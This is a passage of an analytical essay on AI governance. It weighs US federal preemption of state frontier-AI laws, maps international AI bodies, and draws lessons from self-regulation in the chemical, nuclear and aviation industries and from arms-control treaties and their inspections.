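As introduced, the bill would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois acts as the clause's targets, although the word "new" could be read as sparing existing laws. States would keep their general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, and laws protecting minors.

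On November 19, 2026, Trahan proposed to turn this ceiling into a floor, so that state laws more protective than the federal act would survive. She has not released the full text. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the practical question of who decides whether a state law is "more protective."

Suppose the federal act requires annual audits and gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while a state requires reports within 72 hours but no audits. If a court compares the laws duty by duty, the state keeps its 72-hour deadline and the federal audit requirement also applies. If it compares them as a whole, the state law may count as weaker and lose its deadline. A well-drafted federal floor would have to specify a duty-by-duty comparison.

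The main argument for a ceiling is consistency. Obernolte, announcing the bill, said it would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. At a debate on December 1, CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, argued that conflicting rules cost small businesses the most and could lead some services to leave a state. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Schruers gave the example of online safety law, where some rules require companies to verify users' ages and others restrict the information they could use to do it.

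That kind of conflict is real, but the FRONTIER Act would not remove it, because the bill does not override state laws that protect minors. The three laws it would override are nearly identical, and their heaviest duties fall on a few very rich companies. The argument about compliance costs is much stronger for broad laws that apply to thousands of small businesses, and the bill mostly preserves those.

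Supporters of a floor stress that nobody yet knows which rules work. Doug Fiefia, whose Utah bill failed after the White House opposed it, told the same audience that states can test different approaches. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. He thinks ordinary legal principles could then settle any direct conflict between state and federal duties.

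A better argument for a ceiling is that catastrophic risk crosses state lines. Fiefia himself said the federal government should handle such risks, leaving states to deal with matters like fraud and deepfakes. Congress represents everyone affected, and one competent federal examiner may be more useful than several state offices without technical staff. This argument assumes that Congress will write an adequate law and keep it up to date. If it doesn't, a ceiling stops states from correcting the mistake. The main danger of a floor is that some state adds a costly and pointless duty. Until there is a record of federal enforcement, the floor looks like the safer choice for frontier models.

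One intermediate design, proposed by the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, would divide authority between the states and the federal government step by step over several years. Another was the three-year freeze in the Great American AI Act, which would have expired automatically. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the freeze covered only state laws on the development of AI models. Fiefia objects that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

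### What the international maps count

Researchers who count international rule-makers have to decide what to include, and their totals vary widely. Tallberg and colleagues cite a Council of Europe inventory of 154 AI initiatives by national authorities from 2015 to 2021 and 166 by international organisations, as well as an OECD database with more than 700 national initiatives. Both count a statement of principles and an enforceable law as one initiative each.

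The largest mapping of institutions is *The Emerging Regime Complex for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg coded more than a hundred of them. The institutions have no hierarchy, are concentrated in Europe and differ only weakly in function, according to the summary by Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*. The last finding matters most here, because a division of labour needs bodies that do different jobs.

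Guey and colleagues wanted to know what the institutions stand for. They chose 15 prominent ones and coded three things from public documents: who may join, how much formal machinery exists, and which principles the founding text emphasises. Each principle scores 0, 0.5 or 1, and five of them make up an index of orientation:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

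The EU AI Act scores −2, the lowest possible value, which requires full marks for rights and safety and zero for the other three principles (0 − (1 + 1)). China's proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) scores +2, which could come from full marks for sovereignty, development, openness and safety and zero for rights (3 − 1).

The index leaves out a lot of information. A text that stressed every principle equally would score +1, because three principles add to the total and only two subtract. UNESCO's recommendation gets this score, although Guey and colleagues describe UNESCO as anchored in human rights. A score of zero is also ambiguous, because a text could receive it by balancing rights against development or by barely mentioning either.

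The main finding is that the Western-led bodies admit members selectively and stress rights and safety, while only WAICO and a 2023 Chinese declaration combine membership open to every state with a focus on sovereignty and development. No established global body does both. None of the eight Western and like-minded instruments makes closing the gap between rich and poor countries a central goal, but six of the other seven do. This is probably the most useful result, because it explains why a government in Africa or South Asia might want another organisation.

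The claim about WAICO is weaker. Guey and colleagues scored it from China's announcements, but they could score the bodies they compared it with from negotiated texts. A founder can easily promise openness to all before anyone has argued about money or votes. They gave WAICO one point out of five for formal machinery but the maximum for breadth of membership, although it had no official list of members in June 2026. They acknowledge the problem and offer testable predictions, for instance that few members of the Western-led Global Partnership on AI will join. They did not test whether independent coders would assign the same scores.

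The number of institutions also depends partly on how they are counted. The study lists the UN's scientific panel and its global dialogue, which are separate bodies, in one row. It gives the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI a row each, though they merged their work in 2024.

### Who takes part and what they can enforce

In November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, as Al Jazeera reported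 in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, which Britain will promote when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

| Body or proposal | Who takes part | Who is missing | Can it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits (since 2023) | 28 countries and the EU signed the first declaration, including the US and China | The US and Britain did not sign the Paris summit's declaration in 2025 | No |
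| Network of government AI safety institutes (2024) | The US, Britain, the EU, Japan and six other founders | China | No |
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue (2025) | Open to all UN members | Nobody is excluded | No |
| WAICO (proposed 2025) | No official list in June 2026 | Unknown | Not as proposed so far |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Six countries and ten companies | The US, China, Google and Meta | No |
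| Guterres's framework (November 2026) | A request to all countries | No text to sign yet | No |
| Manchester Compact (November 2026) | Britain, which hopes to persuade the G20 | No signatories yet | No, if it takes the form of a G20 declaration |
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | Countries that ratify it | China | Yes, the countries that ratify it |
| EU AI Act (2024) | The EU's 27 members | Everyone else, though foreign companies must obey it to sell in the EU | Yes, with fines |

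The US and China, where developers build nearly all frontier models, both endorsed the first summit's declaration and belong to the United Nations, but neither can compel a developer to do anything. The EU can fine developers, but only in its own market. The testing institutes have the technical knowledge to check a company's claims, but China is not part of their network. Chinese and American developers therefore have no common inspector.

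### Fragmentation or a division of labour

Some analysts think a collection of institutions is the realistic outcome and can work. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts several institutions within and across functions rather than a single body. There are signs of such an arrangement. The UN panel assesses scientific evidence, the institutes test models, standards bodies write procedures, and the EU enforces a law. If a UN report identified a danger, an institute could design a test for it and a legislature could require the test.

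Many bodies issue principles, but none can inspect frontier developers in both the US and China. Fragmentation in international AI governance therefore does harm mostly by leaving necessary work such as inspection undone. It less often creates contradictory duties, because few of the texts impose any. Merging the existing bodies would not create an inspector unless governments also gave the new body access to companies and the power to report what it found.

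The American state laws are better because they impose real duties, and a company can comply with all of them at once. Their main shared gap concerns stolen model weights. It was copied from one law to another, but a single national law could have had the same gap.

Counting institutions also gives each the same weight. The EU AI Act is one of the 15 entries in Guey and colleagues' study, but it probably constrains developers more than the other 14 combined. A map would not show whether a developer had moved its training, testing or release to escape a rule, or whether one body had received a warning and failed to pass it on.

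## Historical cases of industries that policed themselves

Chemical makers, nuclear utilities and aircraft manufacturers have partly regulated themselves, much as AI developers now do under their own safety frameworks. Researchers and official investigators have had decades to examine the results.

### The chemical industry after Bhopal

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 by making every member adopt Responsible Care, a programme begun in Canada four years earlier.

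The programme's codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for emissions. For example, a member had to pursue "ongoing reduction" of its waste, but could satisfy this by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress, and the programme did not require an outside check. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none for this in the programme's first decade.

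King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this was enough. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then, for each narrow branch of the industry in each year, they estimated what a plant of a given size would normally emit:

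predicted emissions = a + b × size + c × size²

A plant's score was the gap between its actual and predicted emissions, in standardised units. Suppose a plant emits 1,300 weighted pounds when the formula predicts 1,000. The next year it emits 1,200, but similar plants have cut their emissions so much that the prediction is now 800. The plant is cleaner than before, but it has fallen behind similar plants because its excess has grown from 300 pounds to 400.

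Firms that joined Responsible Care tended to be dirtier than others in the same branch of the industry. After joining, their scores improved more slowly than non-members' by 0.045 units a year, about a ninth of the standard deviation in yearly improvement. The gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for each firm's permanent characteristics, but that test relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period.

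They also measured how much faster emissions fell each year after the programme began than before it. The members' figures below come from adding two of their estimates:

| Method | Speed-up among non-members (percentage points a year) | Speed-up among members (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 10.8 | 1.7 |
| Firms, controlling for permanent differences | 11.9 | 1.1 |
| Plants | 13.1 | 5.7 |
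| Plants, controlling for permanent differences | 19.3 | 10.7 |

Members sped up less than non-members by every method, and here the gap is statistically significant even with the controls. Some of the gap could be an illusion, because members would have looked dirtier at the start if they had reported their early emissions more honestly than other firms. The whole industry also cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that the programme failed to speed up its members than that it slowed them down.

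A later study with a different method reached a harsher conclusion. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, estimated that membership reduced accidents, preventing between 0.66 and 2.99 a year per 100 plants, depending on the method.

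Members of the programme may have worked hardest on preventing accidents because an explosion makes the news and damages the reputation of every chemical company, while routine emissions seldom do. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that the harm one company's accident did to the rest of the industry grew after a major crisis and shrank once the industry had set up the programme.

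### Why schemes without penalties attract poor performers

Membership of a scheme like Responsible Care is worth most to heavy polluters, because a polluter that is sued can tell the court it followed the industry's accepted practices. Suppose this protection is worth $5 million to a polluter and $1 million to a clean firm, and that dues are $500,000. Meeting the codes would cost the polluter $6 million and the clean firm, which already meets them, nothing. If nobody checks, the polluter joins, changes nothing and gains $4.5 million. If the association reliably expels firms that ignore the codes, the polluter stays out, because it would have to spend $6.5 million to get $5 million of protection. The clean firm gains $500,000 in both cases, although if nobody checks, that gain is secure only until outsiders notice how many polluters have joined and stop trusting membership as a sign of good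 practice.

Economists call this adverse selection. Lenox and Jennifer Nash looked for it in 2003 by comparing four trade associations' programmes, using a sample of more than 4,000 firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) reports that dirtier firms were more likely to join at least one of the programmes, and cleaner firms were more likely to join another. Only the programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members. Lenox offers expulsion as a speculative explanation, and with only four programmes, some other difference between them could be responsible.

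Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory from 2005. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared 1,136 member and non-member facilities before and after the change and found no significant effect on accidents. This suggests that outside certification is not enough by itself to make self-regulation work.

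Like the chemical industry's early Responsible Care program, AI companies' voluntary pledges have few measurable targets and no penalties. King and Lenox could show that Responsible Care was failing only because the law forced every large plant, member or not, to report the same figures each year. AI developers publish nothing comparable, so failure is harder to detect.

### How nuclear operators came to inspect each other

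In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December the American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise safety standards at all their plants. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the best-known study of INPO, takes its title from a remark by the institute's founding chairman: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." Another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. The writer Jack Devanney adds that the plants are also tied financially, because the Price-Anderson Act in effect makes them insure each other against the cost of a large accident.

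INPO relies on peer inspection. Around 2010, when 26 utilities ran the country's 104 reactors, a team of about 20 people visited each site for two weeks every two years. About a third of the team were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for that one visit. They watched operators in the control room and in simulator exercises rather than working from a checklist. INPO matched industry salaries, so it avoided the shortage of experts that hampers many government inspectors.

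Once a year, the president of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) met privately with the utilities' chief executives and read out a grade for every site, from 1 (best) to 5. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain the grade to the others on the spot. An executive with a bad plant could not easily dismiss these peers, because they understood the business and would suffer too if the plant had an accident.

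Poor grades from INPO embarrassed utilities and also cost them money. The utilities' mutual insurer saw the grades and charged lower premiums for well-rated sites. It also required every plant it covered to belong to INPO or show that it had equally good oversight, and no utility ever chose the second option.

INPO's pressure on plant owners was ultimately backed by the threat of action from the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators slept on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy INPO, and in 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. A panel convened by INPO condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, describe this "regulatory gorilla in the closet" as a major difference from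 Responsible Care. They also mention the nuclear industry's small number of companies and the regulation that limited competition between them.

American nuclear plants have far fewer emergency shutdowns than they did in the 1980s, and their workers' total radiation exposure has fallen to about a sixth of its former level. How much of this is due to INPO is uncertain. Every operator joined, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did, and the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. The system has also missed problems. In 2002, after years of inspections by both INPO and the NRC, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure.

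### What critics say about INPO's secrecy

INPO shows its reports to the NRC but not to the public. GAO, Congress's audit office, examined the consequences in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). In early 1990, for example, NRC staff were drafting a public notice about faulty settings on a type of relief valve. INPO sent the utilities a confidential warning about the same valve, and the NRC dropped its notice as a duplicate. The NRC dropped about 12 notices this way in two years, during which it issued about 180. The utilities learned of each problem, but people living near the plants might not have.

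The NRC carried out ten special inspections of plant management in 1981, then cut them to three to six a year because INPO had begun similar evaluations. By 1991, though, GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections.

INPO replied that publicity would make the utilities less candid. Companies that expected criticism in the newspapers would defend themselves and aim for the legal minimum, and INPO wanted them to exceed it. A federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the reports could stay secret (Environmental Law Reporter, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*, 1992).

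Public Citizen, the consumer group founded by Ralph Nader, nevertheless obtained 56 of the documents, dating from 1992 and 1993, and compared them with the NRC's public reports on the same plants. *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the NRC had noted fewer than half of the shortcomings INPO found. Public Citizen concluded that the NRC had abandoned tough regulation. An NRC spokesman disagreed, saying INPO's inspections went further. Both explanations fit the numbers, and outsiders could not tell which was right without seeing the reports.

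Any AI inspector that promises confidentiality will face the same trade-off. Developers may tell the inspector more, but the public will have to trust that it acted on the information.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. On both flights a faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled in some manoeuvres.

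The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved the Boeing 737 MAX, but Boeing employees did much of the checking. The FAA has long let manufacturers' engineers confirm on its behalf that a design meets the rules. At first it appointed these engineers individually, but from 2009 it let Boeing choose and manage them. About 1,500 Boeing employees eventually did this work, overseen by an FAA office of fewer than 50 people. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to a 2020 review by the Transportation Department's inspector general.

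*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House transportation committee's final report, cites notes from a 2013 Boeing meeting about the concern that describing MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and more pilot training. Those at the meeting agreed to describe it to outsiders as part of an existing system. Boeing had a strong commercial reason to avoid extra training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training for the MAX.

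In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about the test, but nobody told the agency.

Boeing then made MCAS much more powerful. The original version worked only in rare high-speed manoeuvres and could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could move the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time. That month Boeing also asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. The FAA group responsible for training agreed, believing that MCAS was still the limited version. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived this group. Prosecutors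 charged only one of the two, and a jury later acquitted him.

Boeing's silence was only part of the problem, because the FAA's internal divisions had also produced the kind of fragmentation that people usually look for between agencies. The inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but its key certification engineers and the training group did not. In 2019 an international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found that the FAA had never assessed MCAS as one complete system, partly because information about it was scattered across many documents.

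There are signs of capture too. The House committee describes cases where FAA managers overruled their own specialists on other safety questions after Boeing objected. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees doing delegated work, 39 percent said they had felt undue pressure. Congress had also been moving toward more delegation, which the industry wanted, and passed a law encouraging it weeks before the first crash.

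After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet might suffer 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if left uncorrected. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and a second MAX crashed less than five months after the first.

### What Congress changed in 2020

A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA's delegation system was effective and that the agency should keep it. The FAA's acting head had told senators that ending delegation would take 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Congress kept delegation, but the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 changed how it worked.

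Aircraft manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can act without a pilot's command, and face penalties if they hide them. The FAA must check a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates work on critical design features. It also approves each employee who does delegated work and assigns them an FAA adviser they can contact directly. Managers who interfere with these employees can be fined.

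The act also required an expert panel to review how manufacturers handled delegated work. The panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised this work to make it harder for managers to retaliate against the employees doing it, but that managers could still do so because they could influence those employees' pay and their place in the order for layoffs. Soon after passing the act, Congress relaxed one of its safety requirements, a deadline for installing modern cockpit alerts, because the deadline looked likely to delay two further versions of the MAX. In return, Boeing had to make other safety improvements.

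An AI agency with 30 staff would be even more tempted to let developers' employees do its checking. Like MCAS, AI models can also change after a safety test, for instance when a developer trains them further or connects them to new tools. The FAA, however, could refuse to certify an aircraft and had decades of detailed standards to apply. No American agency has comparable standards for frontier models or has to approve them before release.

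### How far the comparisons reach

People study these three cases because something went badly wrong first, so the cases are a poor guide to how self-policing usually turns out. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government distrust. Conclusions about self-regulation can also depend on which examples are chosen. Admirers cite INPO, but an equally relevant example is the voluntary programme under which American investment banks assessed their own risks from 2004. The head of the Securities and Exchange Commission closed it in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

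After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, American oil companies tried to copy INPO by founding the Center for Offshore Safety, but they put it inside the American Petroleum Institute, their main lobbying organisation. Drilling rigs also move between very different sites, while nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few known designs. Oil companies guard their technology from competitors, and AI developers are more like them than like the nuclear utilities in this. A utility with a local monopoly could explain a mistake to its peers without losing customers, but a developer that explains a failed training run may help a competitor.

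AI developers also do not yet suffer much from each other's accidents. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was out of service in June 2026, its customers could switch to a competitor. Four leading developers were involved in hacking incidents that summer, and one of them, Anthropic, still went public in November. A much worse accident might change this, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear utilities, which had little to do with each other before then.

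Even INPO has had little communication with some new reactor companies, many of them developers of very small reactors, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). A group of leading AI developers could have the same trouble communicating with start-ups and with companies that release open models.

AI also changes much faster than any of these technologies. Certifying the 737 MAX took about five years, even though it was a new version of an aircraft that had been flying since 1967. If AI developers were inspected every two years, as INPO inspects plants, several generations of models would go uninspected between visits. King and Lenox published their results more than ten years after Responsible Care began. An equally slow study of an AI scheme founded today would appear in the late 2030s and describe models that had been out of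 use for years.

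## Historical cases of international control of dangerous technologies

Nuclear utilities listened to INPO partly because a federal regulator could shut down their plants. Governments have no regulator above them, so they need some other reason to keep their treaty promises, and many treaties don't provide one.

### What 224 evaluations of treaties found

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues reviewed the statistical research on whether treaties work. They searched 11 databases and 24,096 records for studies measuring the effects of treaties between more than two countries, according to Hoffman's summary in Democracy Without Borders, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They found 224 such studies, 82 of which gave enough detail to pool. To combine outcomes as different as trade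 flows and child labour, they converted each result to a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error.

Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. The worst results were for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which was associated with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* suggests that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing they will face little penalty for breaking them.

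Treaties outside trade and finance did better if they had enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight bodies and transparency rules made no detectable difference. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that a new treaty without enforcement is unlikely to be worth the effort unless it deals with trade or finance. This counts against AI proposals that rely on shared reports and an oversight panel.

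However, there are good reasons to be less pessimistic. The pooled studies covered only 53 of more than 250,000 treaties, as Poirier told Nautilus in *Do International Treaties Work?* Also, a Z-statistic measures how clearly a study detected an effect, which depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. A treaty that cut a harm by 1 percent, with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, would score 5, while one that cut it by 20 percent, with a standard error of 15 percentage points, would score only 1.3.

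Treaties' effects are also hard to judge because countries choose which treaties to join. If mostly well-behaved countries join, a treaty can look effective without changing anyone's conduct. The political scientist Jana von Stein criticized earlier research on an International Monetary Fund commitment on these grounds. Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can both screen its members and constrain them.

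The enforcement result has the same weakness. Governments may agree to penalties mainly when they already intend to comply, so adding penalties to an unpopular treaty might just discourage countries from joining.

Some later research is mildly encouraging. Böhmelt, in *Stronger institutional performance correlates with ecological effectiveness*, studied six international environmental organisations from 2008 to 2018. In the countries they worked with, the predicted level of fine-particle air pollution was about 3 percent lower when the organisations performed at their best than at their worst. But the study compares better and worse performance, so it doesn't show what would have happened without the organisations.

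### When a treaty enforces itself

The economist Scott Barrett developed the standard account of how a treaty can survive without a world government, most fully in his 2003 book *Environment and Statecraft*. He calls a treaty self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving or cheating and no outsider would gain by joining. It must also threaten only punishments that its members would want to carry out.

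Suppose 100 identical countries sign a treaty to cut their pollution. Each country's cut costs it $3.5 billion and is worth $1 billion to every country, including itself. If all 100 make the cut, each gains $96.5 billion. But a country that quits saves $3.5 billion and loses only $1 billion, so countries keep leaving until four remain, each gaining $0.5 billion. If one of the four left, the other three would each be spending $3.5 billion to gain $3 billion, so they would stop too, and the country that left would lose its $0.5 billion gain. The treaty is therefore stable with four members, but it achieves very little.

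In this model, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number that is at least c/b, where c is the cost of a country's cut and b is the benefit of that cut to each country. If the cut cost $98.5 billion, a treaty with 99 members would be stable, but full cooperation would be worth only $1.5 billion to each country. Barrett concludes that large treaties of this kind tend to survive only when countries have little to gain from them.

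A ban on trade with outsiders can give countries a reason to join a treaty and stay in it. Suppose each member's ban costs an outsider $50 million and costs the members nothing. A country that left a treaty of 100 countries would save a net $2.5 billion but lose $4.95 billion from the other 99 members' bans, so it would stay. Joining pays once there are more than 50 members. Reaching that number is difficult, so a treaty can include a clause that delays its start until enough countries have ratified it.

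Trade treaties work even without formal penalties, perhaps because if one country raises its tariffs, its partner can raise tariffs in return.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. In March an American government committee published the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which proposed putting all dangerous nuclear activity under an international body. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, he added compulsory inspections and the threat of sanctions.

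Bernard Baruch's speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), describes an authority that would own or manage every atomic-energy activity that could threaten world security, beginning with uranium and thorium supplies, and license all other atomic-energy activities. This would make inspection easier, because if only the authority could legally run a dangerous plant, any such plant run by someone else would be "an unambiguous danger signal".

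The two sides disagreed about what should happen first:

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First | A working system of inspection and punishment, with no veto to protect violators | A ban on atomic weapons, with all stocks destroyed within three months |
| Later | The United States stops making bombs, disposes of its stock and hands over its remaining knowledge | Control and inspection, under the Security Council |

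The Baruch Plan would have opened Soviet mines and plants to inspectors while the United States still had its bombs, leaving the Soviet Union exposed if Washington changed its mind halfway. The Soviet counterproposal would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. Baruch warned that a country that seized one of the proposed international authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months.

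Soviet documents suggest that a better sequence would not have saved the Baruch Plan. David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, describes how a scientific adviser warned in October 1946 that Moscow seemed to oppose all verification. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, then proposed inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. But Stalin had already launched a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb. Andrei Gromyko, who presented the Soviet proposal, said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

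The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed Baruch's proposals in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council stopped them from going further, and a US Energy Department history in the department's online archive, OSTI, calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947. The plan failed because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was willing to let the other be the only country with atomic bombs, even briefly.

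*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers mostly treat the plan as a warning, although some credit such radical proposals with widening the range of ideas that governments will consider. The United States and China would face the same problem of sequence if they agreed to limit AI. Disarmament would also be harder to verify for AI, because a copy of a model's weights fits on a few hard drives, whereas inspectors can weigh uranium.

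### What inspectors missed in Iraq

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Until the 1990s these inspections resembled an audit. A country declared its nuclear material, and inspectors checked that none of it was missing.

When governments negotiated the nuclear inspection rules in 1970 and 1971, West Germany and Japan wanted to protect the commercial secrets of their growing nuclear industries. The governments chose to limit routine inspections to agreed points in declared facilities.

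Iraq was a member of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main research centre at Tuwaitha. They found the declared material in order while Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium in other buildings on the same site. The programme became known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Iraq may have been less than a year from its first nuclear test.

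CSIS reports that Iraq had about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than the 25 kilograms the IAEA considers enough for a bomb. Inspectors knew about this uranium, which was mainly imported reactor fuel that Iraq had declared. But they did not know that Iraq was secretly working on enrichment, or that it had begun a crash plan to make a bomb from the declared fuel after invading Kuwait in August 1990.

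Fragmentation made the problem worse. Export offices and intelligence agencies in several countries had noticed some of Iraq's purchases, but they had no regular way to tell the inspectors.

Between 1991 and 1993, the IAEA's board confirmed that the agency should check whether a country's declaration was complete as well as correct. The Additional Protocol of 1997 gave inspectors more information, access to undeclared places at short notice and wider rights to take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of enriched uranium on walls or equipment. This main reform came six years after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, and it applies only to the countries that accept it, 133 by CSIS's count. Syria was not one of them, and the IAEA largely missed a reactor there that Israel bombed in 2007.

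The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may have kept many countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine do today. CSIS thinks inspections probably helped, though it accepts that nobody can know what would have happened without the treaty. The treaty has no enforcement mechanism of its own, so other countries have punished suspected violators with sanctions and air strikes, which a study that looked for penalties only in treaty texts would miss.

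*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls nuclear inspection one of the strongest precedents for controlling the computing power behind AI. But *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) points out that nuclear energy uses well-defined techniques and specific materials that are unevenly spread around the world. Training a model also leaves no radioactive trace, and DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 chips, few enough to fit in an ordinary building. An inspector who visited only declared data centres could easily miss undeclared ones, as nuclear inspectors missed undeclared sites in Iraq. Records of chip sales would help to find them.

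### A biological weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975, but it set up no inspection body. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused member may have a veto. The convention also allows laboratories to keep dangerous microbes for vaccines and other peaceful uses, so whether a stock is banned depends partly on its purpose.

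The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention, then secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible.

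The matter took more than a decade to settle. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then mapped where the victims had been on April 2, 1979, and found that most had been in a narrow strip directly downwind of the military site.

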